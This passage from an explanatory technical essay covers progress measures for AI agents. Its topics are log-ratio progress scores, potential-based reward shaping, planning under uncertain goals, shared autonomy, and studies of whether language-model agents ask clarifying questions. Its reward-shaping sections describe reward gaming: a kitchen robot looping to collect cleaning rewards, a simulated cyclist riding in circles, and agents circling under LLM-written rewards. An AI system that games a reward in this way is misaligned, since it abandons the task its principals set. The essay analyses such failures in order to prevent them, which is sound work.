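The progress advantage closed about half the gap between random and perfect choice, but on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks, both models did better with a single attempt that always took the likeliest token than with attempts chosen by the progress advantage. In a separate test on 100 WebShop tasks, the progress advantage chose a successful attempt 35% of the time, against 33% for Oh and colleagues' reproduction of AgentPRM. This rose to 38% when they trained the agent on WebShop and used the version from just before that training as the reference.

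The second test measured how well the score separated successful runs from failed ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models, the progress advantage averaged 0.781 on airline customer service, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge averaged 0.644. On retail customer service, the judge did better, averaging 0.818 against 0.671. The airline results are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. For Qwen3-14B, which solved 12% of them, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96.

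Picking the best of 25 combinations inflates these results. With one fixed combination per application, the progress advantage still ranked best on average among eight methods for choosing attempts. For predicting failure, it came second to the Claude judge.

The third test used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators had marked the decisive error in each run, and the step with the lowest score was taken as the predicted error. The task was hard for all the methods. On the hand-crafted part of the collection, the progress advantage did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on 2,500 annotated failures.

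### Does the ratio really measure progress?

The derivation assumes that training found the optimal policy, which is difficult to check from the two models alone. Any trained policy is optimal for some reward, provided the reference gives every action some probability. If the reward is defined as β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], the formula holds with Ṽ = 0 in every state. This is true for badly trained agents too, so the equation is not evidence that the ratio measures progress toward the developers' intended goal, and the case for that rests on the experiments.

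Other experiments give some reason to doubt the theory. If it held, the trained model's actions would have an average Q̃ at least as high as the reference's in every state. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning by sampling 16 actions from each version in the same states. The trained version's actions were better in only 46.8% of states on a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game. After an inserted error, its actions were better in 67.3% and 65.7% of states, respectively.

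This doesn't refute the formula directly, because Zhu and colleagues measured something other than Q̃. In FrozenLake, they assumed perfect play after the action, and in the coding task, they counted how many tests the code passed at that step. A trained model might choose a step that suits its own later behaviour but would be poor for a perfect player, just as the login page suits only an agent with a password. But training often falls short of the optimum, which could also explain the results, and there isn't enough evidence here to tell the two explanations apart.

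The ratio may also reflect which model produced a run. On a set of command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues added up the log ratios over whole responses, including the model's reasoning. The total was about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the original model's. In theory, all successful runs of the same task should have the same total if the environment is deterministic and only success is rewarded. The two models may have solved different tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Still, it seems safer to use the score to compare several runs by one agent, as Oh and colleagues did, than runs by different agents.

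The choice of reference also matters. Developers often release only the first and last versions of a model, so the ratio reflects all the training in between, including training on example answers. Oh and colleagues argue that the reference should be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. They made intermediate references by merging the two models' weights. Simple averaging mostly made failure prediction worse, while a merging method designed to reduce interference usually improved it. Many developers also limit the size of each update instead of penalizing distance from the reference. Oh and colleagues show that this has a similar effect if the model stays close to its reference, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

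Even with an optimal model and the right reference, the ratio measures progress toward what training rewarded. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, an airline agent correctly refuses to cancel a booking because the airline's rules forbid it. Most of the words in its explanation score well. The refusal is progress for the airline, but not for the customer who wanted to cancel.

The model's input includes the instruction, so the score can change with what the principal asks for, but it can't reflect a difference that isn't in the text. Suppose two people tell their robots to "clear out the fridge", and only one of them wants the medicine kept. If the rest of the robots' input is also the same, each version of the model assigns the same probabilities in both kitchens. Throwing out the medicine therefore gets the same score in both, although it is harmful in only one.

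## Using a progress measure as a reward

Besides using hindsight relabeling, developers can help a robot that rarely earns a reward by also rewarding its progress, which they call reward shaping. Setlur and colleagues did this when they added their progress scores to the training reward. However, a badly chosen progress reward can teach the robot to keep collecting that reward instead of finishing the job.

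### A robot that profits from mess

Suppose the developer pays the kitchen robot 1 for each item it newly cleans, counting the garbage as an item, and nothing for finishing. The sink is dirty, the garbage is full and γ is 0.9. If the robot washes the sink and empties the garbage, it earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the run ends. But it can also leave the garbage, wash the sink, mop the clean floor, which dirties the sink, wash the sink again, and so on forever. Every second action then earns 1, so the return is

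1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

A longer loop gives an even higher return, about 7.80. After washing the sink, the robot can clean the already clean fridge, which makes a mess, then clean the floor, the sink, the counters and the sink again, and repeat. Four out of every five actions earn a reward of 1.

A bonus for finishing would have to exceed about 3.7 to make finishing better than the loop between sink and floor, or about 49 if γ were 0.99. Rewarding each item only once per run would stop the loops, but the robot could still get a higher return by making a mess. It could start with the clean fridge and then clean the floor, the counters, the garbage and the sink for a return of about 3.10, compared with 1.9 for simply finishing.

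Real learners have found such loops. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to pay for progress without making loops profitable. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for every step from s to s′:

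F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem has two halves. The first, sufficiency, is that for any Φ, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. To prove it, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All that remains is

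γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the run ends, the developer can make that term zero by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it can't change which policy is best. V(s) and Q(s,a) both fall by Φ(s) under any policy, so the advantage of each action stays the same.

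In the kitchen, let Φ be the number of goal conditions that hold, and let the base reward, meaning the reward before shaping, be 1 for finishing. Four conditions hold at the start. Washing the sink adds 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5. If the robot then mops the floor, it gets 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, which more than cancels the gain. If it empties the garbage instead, the run ends and it gets 0 − 5 = −5. That looks like a harsh penalty for finishing, but the totals come out equal:

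- Finishing: 0.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.
- Looping: (0.5 − 0.9 × 1.4)/(1 − 0.81) = −4.

| Robot's behaviour | 1 per newly cleaned item | Potential-based shaping alone | Shaping plus base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the sink, empty the garbage | 1.9 | −4 | −3.1 |
| Alternate between sink and floor | 5.26 | −4 | −4 |

Finishing now is better by 0.9, which is exactly what the base reward contributes. The number of conditions met is a poor measure of distance from the goal in this kitchen, but the theorem doesn't require Φ to be accurate.

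### Is every other bonus unsafe?

The second half of the theorem, necessity, is that no other kind of added reward is safe in every task. If F isn't a potential difference, adding it changes the best policy for some combination of transition probabilities and base reward, though not necessarily in the task at hand. The abstract of the 1999 paper qualifies the result with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

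For example, suppose the robot gets the base reward of 1 for finishing and a bonus of only 0.01 per newly cleaned item. After discounting, the bonuses total at most 0.1, even if the robot earns one at every step forever. Finishing is worth at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 from any of the 64 states, and delaying it loses more reward than any extra bonuses could add. So the bonus is harmless here, but the developer has to know the kitchen and the discount factor to be sure of that.

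A designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid, may still have no safe addition to the reward other than potential-based shaping. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove this in *Calculus on MDPs*, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions might lead to them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies when the task's transition probabilities are fully known.

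### When the run ends

Terminal states must have a potential of 0, which is easy to forget, especially if a neural network learns the potential. Suppose only the fridge is dirty and the robot can also end the run by declaring itself done. The base reward is still 1 for a fully clean kitchen and 0 otherwise.

If the developer uses the number of conditions met as the potential even in terminal states, stopping at once gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The five-step routine gives 0.9⁵ × 6 − 5 ≈ −1.46 from shaping and 0.66 from the base reward, for a total of −0.80. The robot therefore does best to stop immediately and leave the fridge dirty. With terminal potentials of 0, stopping gives −5 and finishing gives −4.34, so the robot cleans the kitchen.

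Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain the condition intuitively in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and takes it away on the next step. A run that ends has no next step, so the agent would keep the last state's potential.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the condition that terminal potentials be 0. Under that condition, if only reaching the goal is rewarded, every finished run that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. Allowing other terminal potentials gives the learner more guidance but loses the guarantee.

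### An unchanged optimum can still be hard to learn

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values already include Φ. A potential is therefore a first guess about values, which experience later corrects. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks or to every way of choosing actions.

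Learning can be slow even when the potential is a perfect guess of the optimal value. Müller and Kudenko used V\*, the true optimal value, as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The best action then always gets a reward of 0, and any other action gets less. A learner whose action values started at 0 converged quickly, but learners that started at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best action already found, and starting at −1 can make a mediocre action look better than all the untried ones.

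*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tests how different potentials affect an agent that can't see the whole map. The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in a line of lava or, in an easier task, a wall. Stepping into lava ends the run. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area. The theorem still applies almost exactly, because the sum telescopes along every run, whatever the agent can see. Only runs that reach the 324-step time limit leave a remainder, which is at most 4% of the largest potential.

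The base reward was between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on speed, and 0 otherwise. One potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was the negative of the length of the shortest path around obstacles, with each distance divided by its starting value. As a control, the researchers used a bonus that rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize moving away. They fixed the main comparisons in advance and trained ten agents per condition for 3 million steps each. The table gives the results for the lava task.

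| Added reward | Average success over training, 7 × 7 view | Same, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Same, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Bonus without a charge | 0% | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

Without shaping, the agent mostly failed because it couldn't find the opening. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential often leads toward the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping is only borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499), but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Some of the benefit may come from added information rather than from shaping itself, because the potential uses a map that the agent never sees.

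None of the 20 agents trained with the one-sided bonus learned either task. An agent can collect about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two squares, while the task itself never gives a reward of more than 1.

The early deaths happen because the potential must be 0 at terminal states, including lava. Both potentials are negative elsewhere, so stepping into lava brings an immediate gain. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. The total reward from the potential is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. For a real robot, deaths during training could matter as much as the final policy.

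Shaping could even prevent learning in the easier task. With the 5 × 5 view, all ten unshaped agents learned to cross the wall, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did and went in circles until time ran out. When the potential is negative, an agent earns a small positive reward for every step it stands still far from the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, for unknown reasons.

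### Rewards written by a language model

Developers can also ask a language model to write the progress reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python reward functions for small grid tasks such as DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. These rewards weren't potential-based, so they weren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

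The most damaging mistake was rewarding something the agent could do at every step. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The model also made errors about the interface, such as treating the codes for turning and moving as compass directions. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

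To repair a reward function, the researchers trained an agent with it for 500 episodes, then sent the model the function's code, the success rate, the average reward and warnings about likely faults. For example, a high reward with few successes triggered a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. The model could revise its code up to three times. In the run with the key-holding bonus, the model removed that bonus, kept the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, and added a penalty for standing still too long. Success rose from 29% in the first trial to 99% after full training.

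| Success rate | No shaping | First version | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping in the table did worse than no shaping. On the first two, much of the gain seems to come from telling the model what to avoid. When Wang and colleagues sent only the numbers, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they added a fixed list of common mistakes, but no warnings about the particular function, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. When they gave three models the list and a full description of the interface from the start, revision raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant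 after correction for multiple tests.

The warnings could also mislead the model. In simulated running and hopping, the software had no yes-or-no test of success, so it recorded a success rate of zero. The high-reward warning therefore appeared in every round, and the model removed useful parts of the reward.

### What shaping can't add

Potential-based shaping preserves the incentives in the base reward but doesn't add any that are missing. Müller and Kudenko point out that it can't create an incentive to end in the goal. In the kitchen example, finishing and looping both scored −4 from shaping, so only the base reward distinguished them.

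The same is true of the medicine in the fridge. Suppose the base reward is 1 for a clean kitchen, whatever happens to the medicine, and keeping the medicine takes no longer than throwing it out. To protect the medicine, a developer might add 10 to the potential while it is in the kitchen. If the robot throws the medicine out on the first step, it loses 10. If the robot keeps the medicine, it loses 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 on each step before the last and 10 on the last, for the same total loss of 10 after discounting. The potential may influence what the robot tries first, but it gives the robot no lasting reason to keep the medicine.

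To provide one, the developer has to change the objective, either by rewarding the agent for keeping the medicine in the base reward or by leaving a positive potential on final states that still contain it. Both changes give up the guarantee, which is reasonable when the base reward is incomplete. The guarantee is valuable when the base reward is right but the progress measure is wrong. If the principal wants only the surfaces clean and the base reward reflects that, a potential that also counts the fridge may waste training time, but it can't make cleaning the fridge the best policy.

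Checks like those of Wang and colleagues can detect a progress reward that conflicts with the success test, but they can't detect an omission that the two share. If the test covers only the six conditions, a robot that cleans the kitchen and throws out the medicine gets a high reward and a perfect success rate, and the checks give no warning.

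## Progress when several goals are still possible

Every measure of progress so far requires a single goal or reward function. A robot told to set the table in a home with two tables still has two possible goals, setting the dining table or setting the kitchen table, and an action that brings it closer to one can take it further from the other.

### Two tables and four rules

Suppose the principal will say which table she means when she gets home, and the robot has time for one move before then. It can wait, take the dishes out of the cupboard, or carry them to the dining room. Carrying them to the dining room saves the most time if she wants the dining table, but otherwise the robot has to carry everything back.

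| Move | Minutes left if she wants the dining table | Minutes left if she wants the kitchen table |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Take out the dishes | 9 | 9 |
| Carry them to the dining room | 7 | 13 |

The time spent moving doesn't count, because the robot would otherwise stand idle. If it counted from the start, the advantage would disappear, because the trip to the dining room must take at least three minutes. If the trip were shorter, the dining table would have been less than 10 minutes away to begin with.

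One rule is to choose the lowest expected cost-to-go. Let p be the probability that she means the dining table. Taking out the dishes leaves 9 minutes in either case. The trip leaves

7p + 13(1 − p) = 13 − 6p,

which is less than 9 when p is above 2/3. If the family's habits suggest p = 0.8, the trip leaves 8.2 minutes on average, so the robot should go.

A more cautious rule forbids any action that would make some completion worse than waiting would. It allows taking out the dishes, which lowers both figures from 10 to 9. It forbids the trip, which raises the kitchen figure to 13, however unlikely the kitchen table is, as long as the robot hasn't ruled it out. At p = 0.99, following this rule adds nearly two minutes on average.

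The minimax regret rule also ignores p. The regret of a move under a completion is how much worse it is than the best move for that completion. The best figures are 7 for the dining table and 9 for the kitchen table, so taking out the dishes has regrets of 2 and 0, the trip 0 and 4, and waiting 3 and 1. The rule picks the move whose largest regret is smallest, which here is taking out the dishes.

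Finally, the robot can compare weighted average costs, with weights that reflect importance as well as probability. If the weights are the probabilities alone, this is the expected cost again. But suppose the kitchen table is for the children's supper, and each minute of delay there matters k times as much. Compared with taking out the dishes, the trip saves 2 minutes with weight 0.8 and loses 4 minutes with weight 0.2k, so it is worse when k is greater than 2.

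The no-worse rule is attractive because it needs neither probabilities nor weights. A move that passes it and improves at least one completion beats waiting under every set of positive weights. The trouble is that sometimes no useful move passes. In the kitchen with the dirty fridge, cleaning the fridge lowers the cost-to-go from 5 to 4 if the principal meant to include it, and raises it from 0 to 4 if she didn't. The rule forbids this, and no other action helps, so the robot stands still forever. Minimax regret does the same if the robot applies it one step at a time. Waiting has a maximum regret of 1 and cleaning the fridge has a maximum regret of 4, and the comparison comes out the same at every later step. (The no-worse rule also depends on using waiting as the baseline, a choice that the next section examines along with a related idea called non-obstruction.)

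### What a question is worth

The robot could also phone and ask. If it learns the answer before it moves, it can carry the dishes to the dining room when she wants that table and merely take them out when she doesn't. At p = 0.8, this leaves

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4 minutes

on average, compared with 8.2 for the best move without asking. The answer is therefore worth 0.8 minutes, and the call is worthwhile only if it costs the two of them less than that. Another way to get the same figure is to take the expected regret of the move the robot would otherwise make. The trip has a regret of 4 with probability 0.2, which is 0.8.

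Below p = 2/3, the robot would take out the dishes without asking, so the answer is worth 2p minutes. Above 2/3, it is worth 4(1 − p) minutes. The value peaks at 4/3 of a minute when p = 2/3, compared with 1 minute when p = ½. So the question is worth most when the choice between moves is closest, which needn't be when the robot is most uncertain about the goal. A question about where to leave the mop is worth nothing at any probability, since no answer would make the robot's choice a mistake. The value also depends on which moves are available. If the robot could also carry the dishes to the kitchen table, leaving 7 minutes for that table and 13 for the other, the answer would be worth 8.2 − 7 = 1.2 minutes.

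Asking is a different kind of progress from cleaning or carrying because it leaves one possible completion instead of two. After the call, the dishes are still in the cupboard and both tables are still 10 minutes from being set, so a measure based only on the state of the house shows no progress.

An answer can also raise the robot's expected remaining time, which goes from 8.2 minutes to 9 if the principal says "the kitchen table". As with the web agent's login page, the change combines progress and luck. Asking makes 0.8 minutes of progress whatever she says, and luck removes another 0.4 minutes if she wants the dining table or adds 1.6 if she wants the kitchen table. Calling saves an expected 0.8 minutes before the move and nothing after it, because she was going to name the table when she got home anyway.

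### Helping before the goal is known

The most direct use of expected cost-to-go comes from shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same machine. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick doesn't usually specify which object they are reaching for. Many systems predict the goal first and help only once confidence in the prediction is high. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the robot instead helps with all the possible goals at once.

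They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent can't see the whole state and acts on a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Here the state is a pair (x, g). The position of the arm, x, is known, and the user's goal, g, is hidden and doesn't change. The user's joystick movements, u, are the evidence about g. At each moment, the robot does the following:

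1. For each goal, it works out how likely the user's latest movement would be. The likelihood falls exponentially with the cost that the movement wastes. A push that wastes nothing on the way to the cup and one unit on the way to the canteen is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the user wants the cup.
2. It updates its belief b(g) by Bayes' rule. If the two goals were equally likely before that push, the cup now has a probability of about 73%.
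3. For each goal, it computes Q_g(x,u,a), the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for that goal.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest average, Σ b(g) Q_g(x,u,a), where the sum runs over the goals.

Only the user's movements count as evidence of the user's goal. If the arm's own motion also counted, drifting toward the cup would raise the robot's estimate of the probability that the user wanted the cup, and the arm would drift further.

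The averaging in the last step is an approximation. The exact solution would find the policy with the lowest expected cost given that the robot has to act on its belief until it can tell the goals apart, and in continuous space that is generally too hard to compute. Hindsight optimisation swaps the order of two operations. It finds the best cost for each goal separately and then averages:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) V_g(x).

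This amounts to assuming that the goal will become known at the next step. The result is never higher than the true cost, because knowing the goal can't increase the cost of the best plan. The calculation is also fast enough for the robot to update its help 50 times a second.

How much the robot can help before it knows the goal depends on where the possible goals are. If the robot's hand is directly between two objects, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the robot does little until the user's movements favour one of them. If both objects are ahead, moving forward brings the hand closer to both.

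### What the users thought of it

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports three user studies. In the first, ten people with robotics experience used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, they were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joystick less (p = 0.021) than with a system that predicted their goal before helping. But they felt less in control (p = 0.007), and one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the predicting system) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though with so few people the difference from neutral wasn't statistically significant.

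The objective averages the cost of reaching each goal but leaves out how it feels to be overruled along the way, which is what the complaint is about. The 2015 version did include a penalty for departing from the user's command. In practice, this made the arm carry out the command plus the robot's own preferred motion, which evidently wasn't enough to make people feel in charge.

In the second study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by the arm. This task was harder because the joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The predicting system gave no help 69% of the time because its confidence was too low, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold for helping. By then, users had already done the hard part, turning the fork to point down. With hindsight optimisation, they succeeded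 more often and finished faster, and 8 of the 22 whose data were included never had to switch which directions the joystick controlled. They still felt less in control than with the predicting system, but this time they ranked hindsight optimisation above it (p = 0.006), so people seem willing to give up some control when the task is difficult enough.

Users weren't willing to let the robot choose the goal. A fully autonomous version that picked the bite itself was the fastest, but one user remarked that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." Hindsight optimisation also worked poorly when the user's goal was missing from its list. When the camera slightly misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

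In the third study, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. Compared with predicting a person's goal before acting, hindsight optimisation reduced the time people spent idle or in the robot's way. The effect on total time was mixed, partly because a robot that commits to one box can use a better motion planner.

The method also assumes that users pursue their goals as if the robot weren't helping. The later studies cast some doubt on this, since some people let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it at the end. Javdani and colleagues point to work by Stefanos Nikolaidis and others that drops the assumption and has the robot learn how readily each user adapts to it, but they note that this more general model is too hard to compute for continuous movements.

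### Why hindsight optimisation never asks

Suppose the phone call about the table takes half a minute. If the robot calls first, the expected time is 0.5 + 7.4 = 7.9 minutes, which is less than the 8.2 expected without calling, so it should call. Hindsight optimisation scores each action as if the robot will know the goal at the next step whatever it does. Skipping the call therefore scores 7.4 minutes and making it scores 7.9, so the robot skips it. It then has to choose its move without the answer, and the expected time is 8.2 minutes.

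The same thing happens with any question. Asking doesn't change the state of the world, so the formula gives it the same penalty as doing nothing, plus a penalty for the question itself. If that second penalty is above zero, the question ranks below doing nothing.

Javdani and colleagues accept this because a person holding a joystick supplies information continuously, and because earlier research suggests that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle. Their reasoning is sensible for a robot arm, but it doesn't carry over to a robot that receives one sentence of instruction and then works alone in the kitchen, because that robot gets no further information unless it asks.

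### Waiting in the right place

A robot that can't ask which goal is intended can still prepare for the possible ones. *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2019) proposes two kinds of state to aim for. A centroid has the smallest average distance to the possible goals, and a minimum covering state has the smallest maximum distance. In the table example, having the dishes out of the cupboard is both, with an average and a maximum of 9 minutes. If the two goals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the centroid is in the dining room instead.

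In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) use centroids to plan against an opponent. In their example, a police patrol doesn't know whether a fugitive is heading for the bus, the train or the plane. An earlier method kept the patrol still until it had inferred the fugitive's destination, which could be too late. The new method sends the patrol toward a centroid immediately.

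A minimum covering state can differ from the minimax regret choice. Suppose the principal might want either dinner in the dining room or a picnic in the park. One way of preparing leaves 2 minutes of work for the dinner and 20 for the picnic, and another leaves 12 and 19. The second is the minimum covering state because its maximum is 19 minutes instead of 20, although it saves one minute on the picnic and adds ten to the dinner. The first is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is 1 minute, compared with 10 for the second.

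Centroids suit a situation that Karpas (2022) describes in *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning*, in which one of the goals will arrive later and there is time to prepare for it. To find a centroid, Karpas models one agent per goal. The agents first act together at no cost, then split up to pursue their own goals at the usual cost. In the lowest-cost joint plan, they split up at a centroid, which a standard planner can find orders of magnitude faster than the 2019 method. Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo (2024), in *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search*, report algorithms that scale much better still.

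Because this model doesn't penalize preparation, a centroid can be a poor target if the robot learns the goal early. The fully clean kitchen satisfies the principal whether or not she meant the fridge, so its average distance to the two completions is 0. But when only the fridge is dirty, the average goes from 2.5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 as the robot cleans it. With time for fewer than three actions, the robot would do better to leave the fridge alone. The average distance to several goals can rise before it falls, just as the distance to a single goal can.

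In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) have a household robot add the cost of finishing its current task in a particular way to the expected cost of the next task from there, then choose the option with the lowest total. For example, the quickest way to clear a table may be to put a dirty plate on the desk, but the sink is better if someone is likely to ask for a clean plate next. In a simulated world of blocks, where a neural network estimated the future costs, this method lowered total cost by 5%, or by 11% when the robot could also rearrange the blocks before receiving any task. These gains are modest and depend on knowing roughly which tasks people tend to ask for.

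### Asking until the regret is gone

Sometimes nobody can supply probabilities, and the completions are reward functions too numerous to list. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) assume the agent knows only lower and upper bounds on the reward for each action in each state. Any reward function within these bounds is a completion.

They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy under reward function r is then r·f, the frequencies multiplied by the rewards and added up. The criterion has three layers:

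- The regret of f under r is the value of the best policy under r, minus r·f.
- The maximum regret of f is its largest regret under any r within the bounds.
- The minimax-regret policy is the one whose maximum regret is smallest.

If that smallest maximum is δ, then no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever reward function is right. The more common maximin criterion, which maximises the worst-case value, gives no such guarantee and tends to be overcautious, because it penalises a policy for bad outcomes that no policy could have avoided.

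Regan and Boutilier compare whole policies, which solves the problem of the robot that stands still forever. If the principal did want the fridge clean, the regret of never cleaning it is the entire value of a clean fridge, rather than the loss from one step's delay. They also allow policies that choose at random. In the table example, a robot that goes to the dining room with probability 1/3 and otherwise takes out the dishes has an expected regret of 4/3 of a minute for either table, below the maximum of 2 for always taking out the dishes. The phone call could also be worth at most 4/3 of a minute.

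To reduce the regret, the agent asks bound queries of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" Suppose a robot needs five minutes to clean the fridge, and a clean fridge is worth somewhere between 0 and 10 minutes of work to the principal. If the robot decides without asking, both cleaning the fridge and leaving it have a maximum regret of 5. So it asks the principal whether a clean fridge is worth at least 5 minutes. If she says yes, cleaning has a maximum regret of 0, and the robot can start without knowing the exact value.

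The choice of query strongly affects how quickly regret falls. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. A better one is to multiply each gap by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that would cause it the most regret, takes that action, and then ask about the reward with the largest result. Regan and Boutilier tested both on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The weighted strategy reduced regret to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty remaining. The widest-gap strategy left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the weighted strategy required queries about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

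The answers in these simulations were correct, and a hundred numerical questions about a problem with ten states is far more than most people would put up with. Still, an agent that asks ordinary questions should also ask only those whose answers could change its plan.

### Do language-model agents ask?

Researchers have begun to measure this by deleting information from well-specified tasks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. They gave agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table shows results for three of the models they tested on tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

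| Model | Asked, tool use | Success without and with the question tool | Asked, software | Success without and with the question tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the tool-use tasks, letting models ask questions recovered much of the performance lost when information was deleted, since the same models succeeded on 87% to 100% of the complete versions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked over twice as many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the instructions described the user as waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. With fewer questions, the gain in its average score for partial progress fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. Asking less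 when the user was busy was roughly the right adjustment, and the model made it without a formula for the value of an answer.

An answer can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in a run. The results on the tool-use tasks were as follows.

| When the information arrived | Success if the goal was missing | Success if an input was missing |
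|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

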